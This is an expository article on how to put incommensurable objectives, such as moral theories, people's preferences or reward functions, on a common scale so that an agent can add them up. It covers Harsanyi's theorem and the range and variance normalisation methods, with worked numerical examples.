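# Normalising incommensurable objectives in a single agent's utility function

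## Why adding up objectives needs a common scale

Normalisation means choosing a scale for each of several objectives so that an agent can add their scores into a single utility function. An objective is anything that ranks or scores the agent's options, such as a moral theory, a person's preferences or an engineer's reward function. An option can be a single act or a policy, which is a rule for acting in every situation the agent may meet. Each objective also has a weight, which is its share before the scores are added. When the objectives are moral theories, the weight is the agent's credence in the theory, or the probability it gives to the theory being right.

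Many objectives have no unit in common. A government deciding on a development programme may have one measure for people's wellbeing and another for harm to the environment, with no given rate for converting between them. The government still has to decide, and the scale it picks for each measure can determine what it decides.

### Utility has no natural unit

The standard way of turning preferences into numbers goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in the 1940s built a utility scale from choices between gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, illustrate it with someone who likes bananas most, coconuts least, and strawberries somewhere in between. They set the utility of a banana at 1 and that of a coconut at 0. The utility of a strawberry is then the probability *s* at which this person is indifferent between a strawberry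 for certain and a gamble that yields a banana with probability *s* and a coconut otherwise. If *s* is 90 per cent, strawberries are nearly as good as bananas for this person, while at 10 per cent they are not much better than coconuts.

The construction works for anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms. The person can compare any two gambles (completeness). Someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C (transitivity). Mixing the same third gamble into both sides of a comparison does not change which side the person prefers (independence). Any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed if its probability is small enough (continuity). Given these axioms, the utility of a gamble equals its expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

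Bananas and coconuts were an arbitrary choice of endpoints. Other endpoints give different numbers, related to the old ones by a positive affine transformation, *u′ = ku + c*, where *k* and *c* are constants and *k* is greater than zero. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is an example. Ratios of differences stay the same, so if the step from coconut to strawberry is three times the step from strawberry to banana on one scale, it is three times that step on all of them. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) uses the term "interval scale" for a moral theory with this much structure. A theory that only ranks options doesn't define the size of the differences between them, so those differences can't be added.

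With only one objective, multiplying its utility function by a positive number *k* or adding a constant *c* doesn't change which option is best. Now suppose an agent adds two objectives, *u* with weight *p* and *v* with weight *q*. Replacing *u* with *u + c* raises every option's total by *pc*, so the order of the options stays the same. Replacing *u* with *ku* gives *pku + qv*, the same sum as keeping *u* and multiplying its weight by *k*. Changing the unit of *u* therefore has the same effect as changing its weight. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) makes the same point about adding different people's utilities. They must be in the same units, but their zero points need not correspond.

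### Harsanyi's theorem, and the weights it leaves open

The best-known argument for adding objectives is a theorem about societies in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955). It assumes a fixed group of people, each with a ranking of gambles that satisfies the axioms above, and an overall ranking that satisfies them too. It also assumes unanimity, meaning that a gamble that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone. Under these assumptions, the overall ranking must order gambles by a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

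In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version of the argument, Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, and the overall scale runs from 0 (both get coconuts) to 1 (both get bananas). Suppose the first of two coin tosses gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry on heads, and gives both of them coconuts on tails. The second gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut on heads, and Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry on tails. Either toss gives Ann an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut, so both are indifferent between the tosses. By unanimity, the tosses are equally good overall. Since coconuts for both have value 0, the overall value of "apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob" is the value of Ann's apple alone plus the value of Bob's strawberry alone. This sum is *aw + sv*, where *a* and *s* are Ann's and Bob's own utilities for the fruit, *w*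 is the overall value of a banana for Ann with a coconut for Bob, and *v* is the overall value of the reverse.

The theorem does not supply *w* and *v*. They depend on how Ann's best outcome compares with Bob's, and that is the very comparison nobody knew how to make. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts this criticism: utilities that come from a separate ranking for each person contain no standard for comparing one person with another, so the most that Harsanyi established is a weighted sum. One can hide the gap by choosing units with the weights already built in and then writing "Ann's utility plus Bob's utility". The sum looks equal, but the weights have only moved into the units. (The premises have critics too. Someone who thinks equality valuable in itself has reason to reject unanimity for gambles.)

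*Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty* (Riedener, 2015) extends the theorem from people to theories of value. If an agent's ranking under uncertainty satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a unanimity condition across theories, the agent ranks options by their expected value. This result has the same gap, because it presupposes that the theories are already comparable in a precise way.

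In the literature on moral uncertainty, the corresponding rule is to maximise expected choice-worthiness. An option's choice-worthiness under a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is right. Its expected choice-worthiness is the sum of its choice-worthiness under each theory, weighted by the credence in that theory. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* that, without a common scale, a theory scored in "micro-utils" gets a million times the influence it should have relative to one scored in "utils".

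### Two choices that turn on the scale

Average utilitarianism scores a world by the average wellbeing of the people in it, and total utilitarianism scores it by the sum. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online essay on joint work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, compares the two in an otherwise empty universe where an agent can create either one person or a thousand. Suppose the one person would have a wellbeing of 10, each of the thousand would have a wellbeing of 1, and the agent is 99 per cent confident in the average view and 1 per cent confident in the total view. Creating one person scores 10 on both views, so its expected value is 10. Creating a thousand scores 1 on the average view and 1,000 on the total view, so its expected value is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99. Creating the thousand therefore has the higher expected value, even though the agent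 has only 1 per cent confidence in the view that favours it.

The problem is more extreme when the essay adds an "exponential utilitarianism", which multiplies average wellbeing by two to the power of the population, and an option of creating ten thousand people. Two to the power of ten thousand has 3,011 digits, so that theory determines the choice at any nonzero credence an agent would realistically assign it.

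Using the raw numbers in the first case makes a one-person world the point of agreement between the two theories, which seems neutral because average and total wellbeing are equal there. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2019) points out that this is a choice. The theories could instead be scaled to agree about the differences between worlds of 10^100 people. Every score on the average view would then be multiplied by 10^100, and the agent would follow that view in nearly all real decisions, even with far more credence in the total view.

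In an example without astronomical numbers, Ecoffet and Lehman used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards, to train software agents on small grid-world versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit *X* people unless the agent diverts it onto a track where it will hit one. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed. Deontology, in this simple form, counts only the harm the agent causes, so diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0. A "boosted" version multiplies every deontological score by ten, which leaves the preferences unchanged. With five people on the track and equal credence in utilitarianism and deontology, the sums are as follows.

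| | Divert | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −5 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |
| Boosted deontology | −10 | 0 |
| Equal-weight sum with deontology | −1 | −2.5 |
| Equal-weight sum with boosted deontology | −5.5 | −2.5 |

The agent diverts the trolley under the original scores and lets it run under the boosted ones. More generally, with credence *C* in deontology and a factor *k* on its scores, the agent diverts when *X* is greater than 1 + *kC*/(1 − *C*). At equal credence, the threshold is two people for *k* = 1 and eleven for *k* = 10. Since Ecoffet and Lehman varied *X* between 1 and 10, a boosted agent with evenly split credence should never divert. They found that the factor strongly affected what their agents did, and they hold that there is no fact about which version of deontology is more correct.

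Dividing each theory's scores by a measure of their spread would make the boosted and original versions identical again. Choosing the measure is harder, because different measures give different exchange rates between deontology and utilitarianism.

### An exchange rate not given, and one that does not exist

People call objectives "incommensurable" in two quite different situations. Sometimes a true exchange rate exists and the objectives, as written down, simply do not include it. Harsanyi thought that comparisons between people were mostly like this. Someone with a spare concert ticket asks which friend would enjoy the music most, and may well get it wrong, but there is something to get wrong. (He was less sure about the pleasures of very esoteric abstract art.)

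At other times there may be no exchange rate between objectives. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* gives the example of one theory on which only happiness has value and another on which only the cultivation of virtue does. Neither theory sets a rate between the two, because each assigns no value to one of them. Averaging the theories' scores would be like averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

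Philosophers disagree about whether any exchange rate still holds between such theories. Jacob Ross proposed finding a pair of options on which the theories do not disagree and using the difference between those options as a shared unit. Christian Tarsney looks for a shared source of value, such as pleasure. MacAskill has argued that choice-worthiness, like electric charge, is a real magnitude that exists whatever units we use to measure it. John Broome thinks most theories of value are incomparable, while Riedener thinks comparisons are generally possible but cannot be precise for some plausible theories. Even a shared unit can leave much undecided, because anchoring the average and total views to each other at a population of one person leads to the opposite choice from anchoring them at 10^100 people.

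The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes incommensurability, the lack of a common unit, from incomparability, where no relation such as "better" or "equally good" holds between two things. Incomparable things are always incommensurable, but incommensurable things can still be comparable, so even without an exchange rate one can know that an option is better without being able to measure by how much.

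### What a normalisation may claim to do

Given this dispute, people may propose a normalisation with different aims. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors distinguish three, using comparisons between people as their example. The first is to report a fact, since someone might claim that everyone's best and worst outcomes really are equally far apart. The second is fairness. Someone might grant that some people have far stronger preferences than others and still scale those preferences down, so that a "utility monster" with enormous desires does not control every social decision. The third is to find a workable scale for reaching an equitable agreement, which someone might want if they think there is no fact about how people's preferences compare. Voters use such a scale when they all score candidates within the same fixed limits.

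The fairness aim is most clearly useful against what the literature calls fanaticism. Suppose an agent is 99.9999 per cent sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001 per cent to a view on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. If the two theories agree on the value of a life, which seems the natural way to compare them, the agent should almost never lie, even to save billions. An agent could accept that comparison as true and still refuse to act on it. The obvious objection to the fairness aim is that a theory can hardly be treated unfairly in the way a person can, and that a theory with low stakes should count as such. "Equal say" is the idea that equally weighted objectives should have equal influence. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors disagree among themselves about whether it has any bearing on how theories really compare, but they think it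 is a promising standard for the other two aims.

What counts as an objection to a rule also depends on what the rule is for. A rule whose exchange rate between two theories changes merely because the available options have changed cannot be measuring how the theories truly compare. In a working scale, the same instability is a drawback that one might accept if the alternatives were worse.

### Looking at one objective or at all of them

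*Intertheoretic utility comparison* also divides normalisations by the information they use. An individual normalisation, such as dividing an objective's scores by their own spread, rescales each objective without regard to the other objectives or any of the weights. A collective normalisation may use all the objectives and weights together, as do the bargaining solutions of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky, which treat the objectives as parties to a negotiation.

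Two conditions from voting theory serve as tests for both kinds. Pareto efficiency requires that if every objective ranks option A above option B, the agent does not choose B. Any sum with positive weights satisfies this, whatever the scales, because A scores higher in every term. The condition therefore doesn't help in picking a scale. If the agent can also randomise between options, then, ties aside, every Pareto-efficient result has the highest sum under some set of scales, so choosing the scales amounts to choosing among the efficient results.

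Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that an agent that chooses A over B does not switch to B when a new option is added and nothing else changes, though it may choose the new option. Fixed scales satisfy this because the scores of A and B don't change. A scale that the agent computes from the available options may not, because a new option can change the spread of one objective's scores and so rescale every difference on that objective, including the one between A and B.

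According to the essay, no normalisation that satisfies Pareto efficiency, individual or collective, can also be independent of irrelevant alternatives or immune to lying about an objective, unless a single objective dictates every choice. For the part about irrelevant alternatives, Ecoffet and Lehman refer to Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem that any non-random voting system that is Pareto efficient and independent of irrelevant alternatives is a dictatorship. An agent could escape the conflict if an outside source gave it a true exchange rate, because it could then set its scales once, but not if it has to derive them from the objectives' own scores.

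## Scaling by the best and worst outcomes

Range normalisation stretches or shrinks every objective until the gap between its best and worst option is the same size. If an objective gives option *a* the score *u(a)*, the rescaled score is

*(u(a) − min u) / (max u − min u)*

where *min u* and *max u* are the scores of the worst and best options. The worst option now scores 0 and the best scores 1. The agent multiplies each rescaled score by the objective's weight and adds the results. Only the division affects the choice, since subtracting a constant never does. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, accordingly defines the rule as a sum in which each person's utility is divided by its range. An objective that scores all options equally has no range to divide by, and the agent can leave it out.

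In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, an agent has 50 per cent credence in each of two theories. The table gives each theory's scores for three options and the expected scores before and after rescaling.

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Expected raw score | Theory 1, rescaled | Theory 2, rescaled | Expected rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 49.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
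| C | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent picks C when it uses the raw numbers, because theory 2 happens to use larger units. After rescaling, it picks B, which is nearly the best option on both theories.

### Why anyone would treat the ranges as equal

Ted Lockhart proposed the rule for moral theories in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), where he called it the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. In any given situation, the agent should treat the highest degree of rightness among the available actions as the same for every theory, and likewise for the lowest. Lockhart defended this as fair competition, arguing that moral theories should compete on the same terms as qualified voters in an election, whose votes count equally however strongly they feel. MacAskill and colleagues compare his rule to range voting, in which each voter scores every candidate on a fixed scale,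 such as 0 to 10, and the highest total wins. They find it unclear whether Lockhart meant to say how theories really compare or only what to do when they can't be compared, and they adopt the second reading.

Andrew Sepielli objected in his *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2006) that the same situation can have higher stakes under one theory than under another. A small lie may matter a great deal on a Kantian view and hardly at all on a utilitarian one, but Lockhart's principle treats the stakes as equal.

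The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses the same scale in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995) to argue against the view that a person's wellbeing consists in having their preferences satisfied. He argues that the only way to compare preferences between people is the "zero-one rule", which gives everyone's worst outcome 0 and everyone's best outcome 1. He thinks this rule is unfair and that a conception of wellbeing is untenable if it permits no ethically acceptable comparisons, so he concludes that wellbeing must be something other than preference satisfaction. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, rejects his arguments that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare preferences. She adds that rejecting a conception of wellbeing because it permits no acceptable comparisons would, if correct, also undermine other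 plausible conceptions of the good.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, defend the scale as an ethical judgement. They use probabilities to measure how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Suppose Ann finds one option as good as a 70 per cent chance of her best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of her worst, and another as good as a 40 per cent chance of her best and a 60 per cent chance of her worst. The strength of her preference for the first option is the difference between her chances of the best outcome, 0.3. If two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent, their impartiality axiom requires society to be indifferent too.

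Together with Harsanyi's conditions, this axiom implies that the weights his theorem left open are all equal. But the axiom already relies on the 0–1 scale to define when two preferences are equally strong. Karni and Weymark acknowledge this. Their measure treats people as if they all had the same capacity for wellbeing, even if they don't.

### Deriving the rule from axioms

The best-known derivation is in Dhillon and Mertens's *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999). "Relative utilitarianism" is their name for range-normalising people's utilities and adding them up with equal weights. They start from Arrow's conditions and weaken them, chiefly the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow's version of that condition allows society's ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two.

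*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives an example of why Arrow's condition is too strict. One person's utilities for three options are 1, 0 and *α*, and another's are 0, 1 and *α*. The third option nearly satisfies both people when *α* is close to 1 and satisfies neither when *α* is close to 0. Arrow's condition requires the same social ranking for every *α* between 0 and 1, because each person's order of the options never changes. Under range normalisation, the totals are 1, 1 and 2*α*, so the third option is best when *α* is above one half and worst when it is below.

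Dhillon and Mertens use seven axioms, which *Trying to understand Dhillon & Mertens's characterization of (normalized) range voting* (2010) restates in plainer words:

- **Individualism.** If every person is indifferent between all options, so is society.
- **Non-triviality.** Society is not indifferent in every case.
- **No ill will.** If only one person has any preferences, society does not always go against them.
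- **Anonymity.** Swapping preferences between people leaves the social ranking as it was.
- **Independence of redundant alternatives.** An option is redundant if some gamble over the other options is exactly as good for everyone. Society's ranking of the other options does not depend on people's preferences about redundant ones.
- **Monotonicity.** This is a weak limit on how the social ranking may change when someone who was indifferent between all options acquires preferences.
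- **Continuity.** This is a limit on sudden jumps in the social ranking as one person's preferences change gradually.

With at least three people and five options, relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies all seven, except in some special cases where people's preferences coincide or are exactly opposed.

The continuity axiom has to be stated carefully, because the ranking under relative utilitarianism can change abruptly when utilities change only slightly. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) gives an example in which one person's utilities for three options are 1, 0.5 + *e* and 0, and another's are 0, 0.5 − *e*/2 and 1. The totals are 1, 1 + *e*/2 and 1, so the middle option is best for every positive *e*, but all three options tie at *e* = 0. But without any continuity axiom, a person's weight could depend on how many others share their preferences.

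Börgers and Choo also give a simpler derivation that makes each assumption's role clearer. It uses an exchange rate between two people. If a planner moves one percentage point of probability from Ann's worst outcome to her best, the rate is the number of points that must move from Bob's best outcome to his worst to leave the planner indifferent overall. Harsanyi's conditions allow any positive rate, and the rate may depend on everybody's preferences. A planner could give extra weight to someone with unusual preferences, as a kind of minority protection, or almost no weight to someone with bad taste.

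Their separability axiom makes the rate between Ann and Bob depend only on Ann's and Bob's own preferences, which excludes minority protection. An invariance axiom then requires the rate to stay the same when people change their minds only about redundant options. If enough different preferences are possible, this forces each person's weight to be constant, so the planner can no longer penalise bad taste. Anonymity makes the constants equal, and the exchange rate is always one to one. (The proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many options as people.)

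*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) shows the role of the two endpoints most clearly. In the paper, an option is "comparable" if each person finds it as good as some gamble over the other options, though the gamble may differ between people. A comparable option therefore lies within the range that the other options set for each person. Under one axiom, removing such an option from the menu does not change how society ranks the rest. Together with the paper's other axioms, this leads to range normalisation over the menu. A similar axiom about options outside the menu leads to range normalisation over all possible options.

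The two versions can favour different options. In an example that Peitler and Schlag take from Pearce, four of five kindergarten children get 1,001 toys under option *x* and 1,000 under option *y*. The fifth child has a fatal illness, and is cured under *y* but dies under *x*. If the range covers only *x* and *y*, each child's preferred option scores 1 and the other scores 0, so *x* wins by four to one. With only two options, the rule just counts how many children prefer each, or adds up their weights if they are weighted. If the range also covers four conceivable options, in each of which a different one of the other children dies, losing a toy becomes a tiny fraction of each healthy child's scale. Then *y* scores nearly 5 in total, while *x* still scores 4.

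Peitler and Schlag also apply the menu version to a single person whose earlier and later selves disagree about when to consume. They give each self the same range and assume that no self cares about past consumption. The rule then favours consumption that rises over the years, because earlier selves also care about later consumption.

### Other anchor points

None of these axioms shows that the best and worst options are the right points to hold fixed. Amartya Sen objected in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that one could just as well give the worst option 0 and make the utilities of all the options sum to 1. With *n* options the mean is then 1/*n* for everyone, so Sen's alternative equalises the distance from the mean to the minimum. Sepielli asked why Lockhart did not equalise the mean and the maximum instead. *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*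 (Sepielli 2013) objects that Lockhart's principle is arbitrary, that it makes the ranking of two actions depend on what else is available, that it can assign inconsistent moral values, and that it can recommend a course of action that is dominated by another.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* responds to the objection of arbitrariness by testing the alternatives on an objective and its opposite. Suppose there are ten equally likely options. One objective scores nine of them 1 and the tenth, *X*, 0, while the opposite objective scores *X* 1 and the other nine 0. They disagree only about whether *X* is better or worse than the rest, and both put the difference at the same size, so with equal weights they should cancel out.

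The mean is 0.9 for the objective that opposes *X* and 0.1 for the one that favours it. The distance from mean to maximum is therefore 0.1 for the opposing objective and 0.9 for the favouring one. Dividing by these distances makes *X* nine times as important to the opposing objective as to the favouring one. Dividing by the distance from mean to minimum reverses this ratio.

| Scale | Size of the gap for the objective against *X* | Size of the gap for the objective in favour of *X* | Weight in favour above which the agent chooses *X* |
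|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Maximum to mean | 10 | 1.11 | 90% |
| Mean to minimum | 1.11 | 10 | 10% |

On the maximum-to-mean scale, an objective that rates a few rare outcomes as disastrous can prevail over its opposite with little more than a tenth of the weight. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors reject both alternatives because they see no case for treating unlikely but extreme goods differently from unlikely but extreme evils. This rules out the two alternatives, at least for someone who wants objectives to have equal say, but it doesn't show that range is the right measure.

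### One lie against twenty billion lives

Their case against range normalisation concerns Sophie, who has 1 per cent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism with bounds on how good or bad things can be. The upper bound is ten billion happy lives and the lower bound is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at the door, and Sophie can save her family by lying.

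If the range covers everything Sophie might ever have to decide, and each life saved counts as one unit, the utilitarian scale is twenty billion units long. Saving a family of four is then worth 4 divided by 20 billion, or 0.0000000002 on the rescaled utilitarian view. On the view that bans lying, a lie moves Sophie from 1 to 0. After weighting by credence, the case for lying comes to about 0.0000000002 and the case against it to 0.01, about fifty million times as large. She could lie only to save more than about 202 million people. Even if her credence in the ban fell to 0.000001 per cent, she would need to save about two hundred.

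Range normalisation limits the influence of an extreme view. The near-absolutist view in the previous section made a lie as bad as failing to save 10^100 lives. With range normalisation, it makes a lie as bad as losing twenty billion lives, which is still far too much influence for a view that Sophie is 99 per cent sure is false.

The trouble arises because the two theories use their scales differently. The ban has only two levels, so any options it distinguishes differ by the full range. Most of bounded utilitarianism's range covers catastrophes and utopias that Sophie will never bring about, so the options she actually faces differ by only a small fraction of it. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely options. A two-level objective scores half of them 0 and half 1, while an objective with rare extremes scores one option 0, one option 1 and the remaining 98 one half. Both have the same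 range, but the average difference between two randomly drawn options is 0.5 for the first objective and about 0.02 for the second, so the first will usually have about 25 times as much influence.

Widening the utilitarian bounds to a hundred billion lives would cut that theory's influence to a tenth, although its ranking of everything Sophie is likely to do would stay the same. Many versions of utilitarianism have no bounds, so they have no finite range to divide by.

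Lockhart's original version avoids the problem in this case because it takes the range over only the options at hand. Sophie has just two options at the door, so the 99 per cent view prevails and she lies. But that view would also prevail if the lie spared her family only a minor inconvenience, which is Sepielli's complaint about stakes again.

### What it would be worth to take control

In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019), Stuart Armstrong suggests interpreting what the different scales measure by imagining someone who cares only about a single objective and asking how much utility they would give up to change who makes the agent's decisions. "Pay" in the title means accepting losses elsewhere.

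For range normalisation, the person is up against a nemesis who wants the worst possible result for the objective. The range is the most they would pay to take over from this nemesis and make the decisions themselves. On the maximum-to-mean scale, they take over from someone who chooses at random. On the mean-to-minimum scale, they never gain control, and pay only to replace the nemesis with the random chooser. Each normalisation divides the objective by the corresponding price, so that the price becomes the same for every objective. (Anyone who reports their own price has a reason to lie about it.)

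Armstrong prefers the maximum-to-mean scale. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he describes the job of an agent with one utility function as moving the world from what a random policy would produce to what the best policy would, and this scale measures that distance. He sees no comparable meaning in the distance between a random policy and complete disaster. He is also unsure why the worst outcome should matter to range normalisation, and he worries that counting it leaves an objective open to extortion.

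Suppose ten equally likely options average 5 on some objective, with a worst score of 0 and a best of 10. Someone who wants this objective to count for less then makes an eleventh option possible, which scores −90. The range grows from 10 to 100, so the objective keeps only a tenth of its former influence over the original ten options, even if nobody ever chooses the eleventh. Maximum-to-mean scaling reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because the new option also lowers the mean. The distance from mean to maximum grows from 5 to about 13.6, and the objective keeps a little over a third of its influence.

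Kenneth Arrow noticed in 1951 that adding or deleting dominated options, which no one has reason to choose, can change the outcome under this kind of scaling. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) avoids the problem with a measure that takes each person's best and worst outcomes only from the Pareto frontier, the options that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. This would exclude a threat that is bad for everyone, but not an option that is terrible for one objective and the best available for another.

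Despite his worry, Armstrong concludes that range normalisation has the best formal properties of the five scales he compares. It treats an objective and its mirror image alike, and duplicating an option does not change it. It also stays the same if the agent first learns a detail that is irrelevant to every objective, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal.

A commenter on Armstrong's essay thought that such properties mattered less than sensible behaviour, and objected to letting far-fetched possibilities determine what an agent does. The commenter proposed giving one dollar the same value on every theory, or replacing the dollar with a small share of everything the agent owns for theories on which money matters little. Armstrong replied that this uses only an objective's local properties, while range normalisation uses the whole objective. The commenter answered that most actual decisions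 are about local changes, but then found a more serious flaw in the proposal. If each extra dollar is worth less than the last on some theory, cutting that theory's budget makes its next dollar more valuable. Scaling that dollar back to the standard value lowers the theory's weight, so its budget shrinks again, and in the limit it gets nothing.

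## Scaling by variance

Variance normalisation uses an objective's scores for every option, whereas range normalisation uses only the best and worst scores. It rescales the objectives so that they all have the same variance, which is the average squared distance of an objective's scores from their mean. For each objective, the agent subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Statisticians call the result a z-score and use it to compare quantities that have no common unit.

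*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* introduces this rule together with two close relatives. MADAM normalisation equalises the mean absolute deviation from the median score. MD normalisation equalises the mean absolute difference between two randomly drawn options. For *n* equally likely options with scores *uᵢ*, mean *m* and median *M*, the three measures are:

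- variance = (1/*n*) Σ (*uᵢ* − *m*)²
- MADAM = (1/*n*) Σ |*uᵢ* − *M*|
- MD = (1/*n*²) ΣΣ |*uᵢ* − *uⱼ*|, over all pairs *i*, *j*

The scores in the following table come from an example by MacAskill and colleagues.

| | Objective 1 | Objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 18 | 10 |
| Option B | 16 | 4 |
| Option C | 6 | 4 |
| Option D | 0 | 22 |
| Range | 18 | 18 |
| Variance | 54 | 54 |
| MADAM | 7 | 6 |
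| MD | 8 | 7.5 |

The two objectives have the same range and variance, so normalising by either doesn't change their relative size. MADAM normalisation divides objective 1 by 7 and objective 2 by 6, which increases objective 2's relative influence by about a sixth. MD normalisation increases it by about 7 per cent. With only two options, the range, standard deviation, MADAM and MD are all proportional to the gap between the options' values, so all the rules lead to the same choice.

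MacAskill (2014) devoted a chapter of *Normative Uncertainty* to the rule, which is called "variance voting" when the objectives are moral theories. Accurate Democracy's *Different uses for voting* proposes the same formula for elections. Voters rate each candidate from 0 to 100, and the formula converts each voter's ratings to z-scores.

### How the measures treat rare extremes

The objection to range normalisation was that it gives too much influence to objectives with only two levels. The table below uses the hundred equally likely options from the previous section and adds a third objective, on which only one option is disastrous. All three objectives have a range of 1.

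| Scores | Standard deviation | MADAM | MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty options at 0, fifty at 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One at 0, ninety-eight at 0.5, one at 1 | 0.071 | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| One at 0, ninety-nine at 1 | 0.099 | 0.01 | 0.020 |

Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the two-level objective to about a seventh of its size relative to the objective with rare extremes at both ends. MD shrinks it to about a twenty-fifth, and MADAM to a fiftieth. Turning an objective upside down doesn't change these numbers, so all three rules also avoid the lopsidedness of the maximum-to-mean and mean-to-minimum scales. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors prefer the three new rules to the older ones because of such cases, but they don't think intuitions about cases can settle which of the three is best.

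The improvement may not be enough for Sophie, who gives 1 per cent credence to an absolute ban on lying and 99 per cent to a bounded utilitarianism. Suppose half of all the options she might face involve lying. The ban's scores then have a standard deviation of 0.5, so lying lowers an option's score by two standard deviations. Given her credences, she may lie to save her family of four only if the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores is below 198 lives. Outcomes at the utilitarian bounds, worth ten billion lives in either direction, raise it above that unless they make up fewer than about four in every ten million billion options. With MD normalisation, the limit is about one in a hundred million, because MD does not square the differences. Whether Sophie may lie under variance normalisation therefore depends on how improbable the extremes are.

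### Equal say

MacAskill and colleagues propose choosing between the measures by whether they give moral theories equal say, meaning influence over a wide variety of decisions in proportion to the agent's credence in each theory. They want to be neutral between moral theories. If an agent is very confident in one theory, a rule for handling uncertainty should not generally recommend acts that are very bad according to that theory, whether it is utilitarian, contractualist or a form of virtue ethics.

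Sepielli objects that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. MacAskill and colleagues accept this objection when there is a fact about how the theories compare, and they defend equal say only for theories that are truly incomparable. For such theories, it makes no sense to say that one has higher stakes in general than the other, so a normalisation cannot misrepresent the stakes. The agent still needs some scale, and MacAskill and colleagues argue that it should not be biased towards either theory.

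To show that such cases are plausible, they compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Both views hold that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one, but this agreement does not supply a consistent exchange rate between their units. Suppose Annie and Betty are both 16, a drug would give each of them nine more years, and the prioritarian counts the square root of a person's years of life. Saving Betty as well as Annie is then worth √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian and 9 to the utilitarian. If both women are 64, it is worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian and still 9 to the utilitarian. The exchange rate is therefore 9 to 1 when the women are 16 and about 16.5 to 1 when they are 64.

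The reply limits what equal say can justify. Someone who thinks that theories can usually be compared has little reason to give them equal say, except as a deliberate safeguard against fanaticism. The objection doesn't arise when the objectives are the preferences of different people, because people can be treated unfairly. In both settings, we must define "influence" before we can check whether a rule equalises it.

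### Distance from indifference

An objective that scores all options equally never affects the agent's choice. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors therefore propose to measure an objective's influence by how far its scores are from the nearest set of equal scores. They picture every objective starting with equal scores, with the same limit on how far it can move from them. Doubling all the differences between an objective's scores doubles both this distance and the objective's influence.

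With two options, A and B, an objective's scores are a point on a plane, with A's score on one axis and B's on the other. Objectives indifferent between the two lie on the diagonal, where the scores are equal. An objective that scores A at −4 and B at 1 is closest to the diagonal at (−1.5, −1.5), about 3.54 away. One that scores A at 3 and B at 4 is only about 0.71 away. To give both objectives the same influence, the agent scales the first down or the second up until the distances match.

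The scores of *n* options form a point in *n*-dimensional space, and its distance to a point of equal scores (*c*, *c*, …, *c*) is the square root of Σ(*uᵢ* − *c*)². This distance is smallest when *c* is the mean, where it equals √*n* times the standard deviation. For a fixed set of options, two sets of scores therefore have the same smallest distance exactly when they have the same variance.

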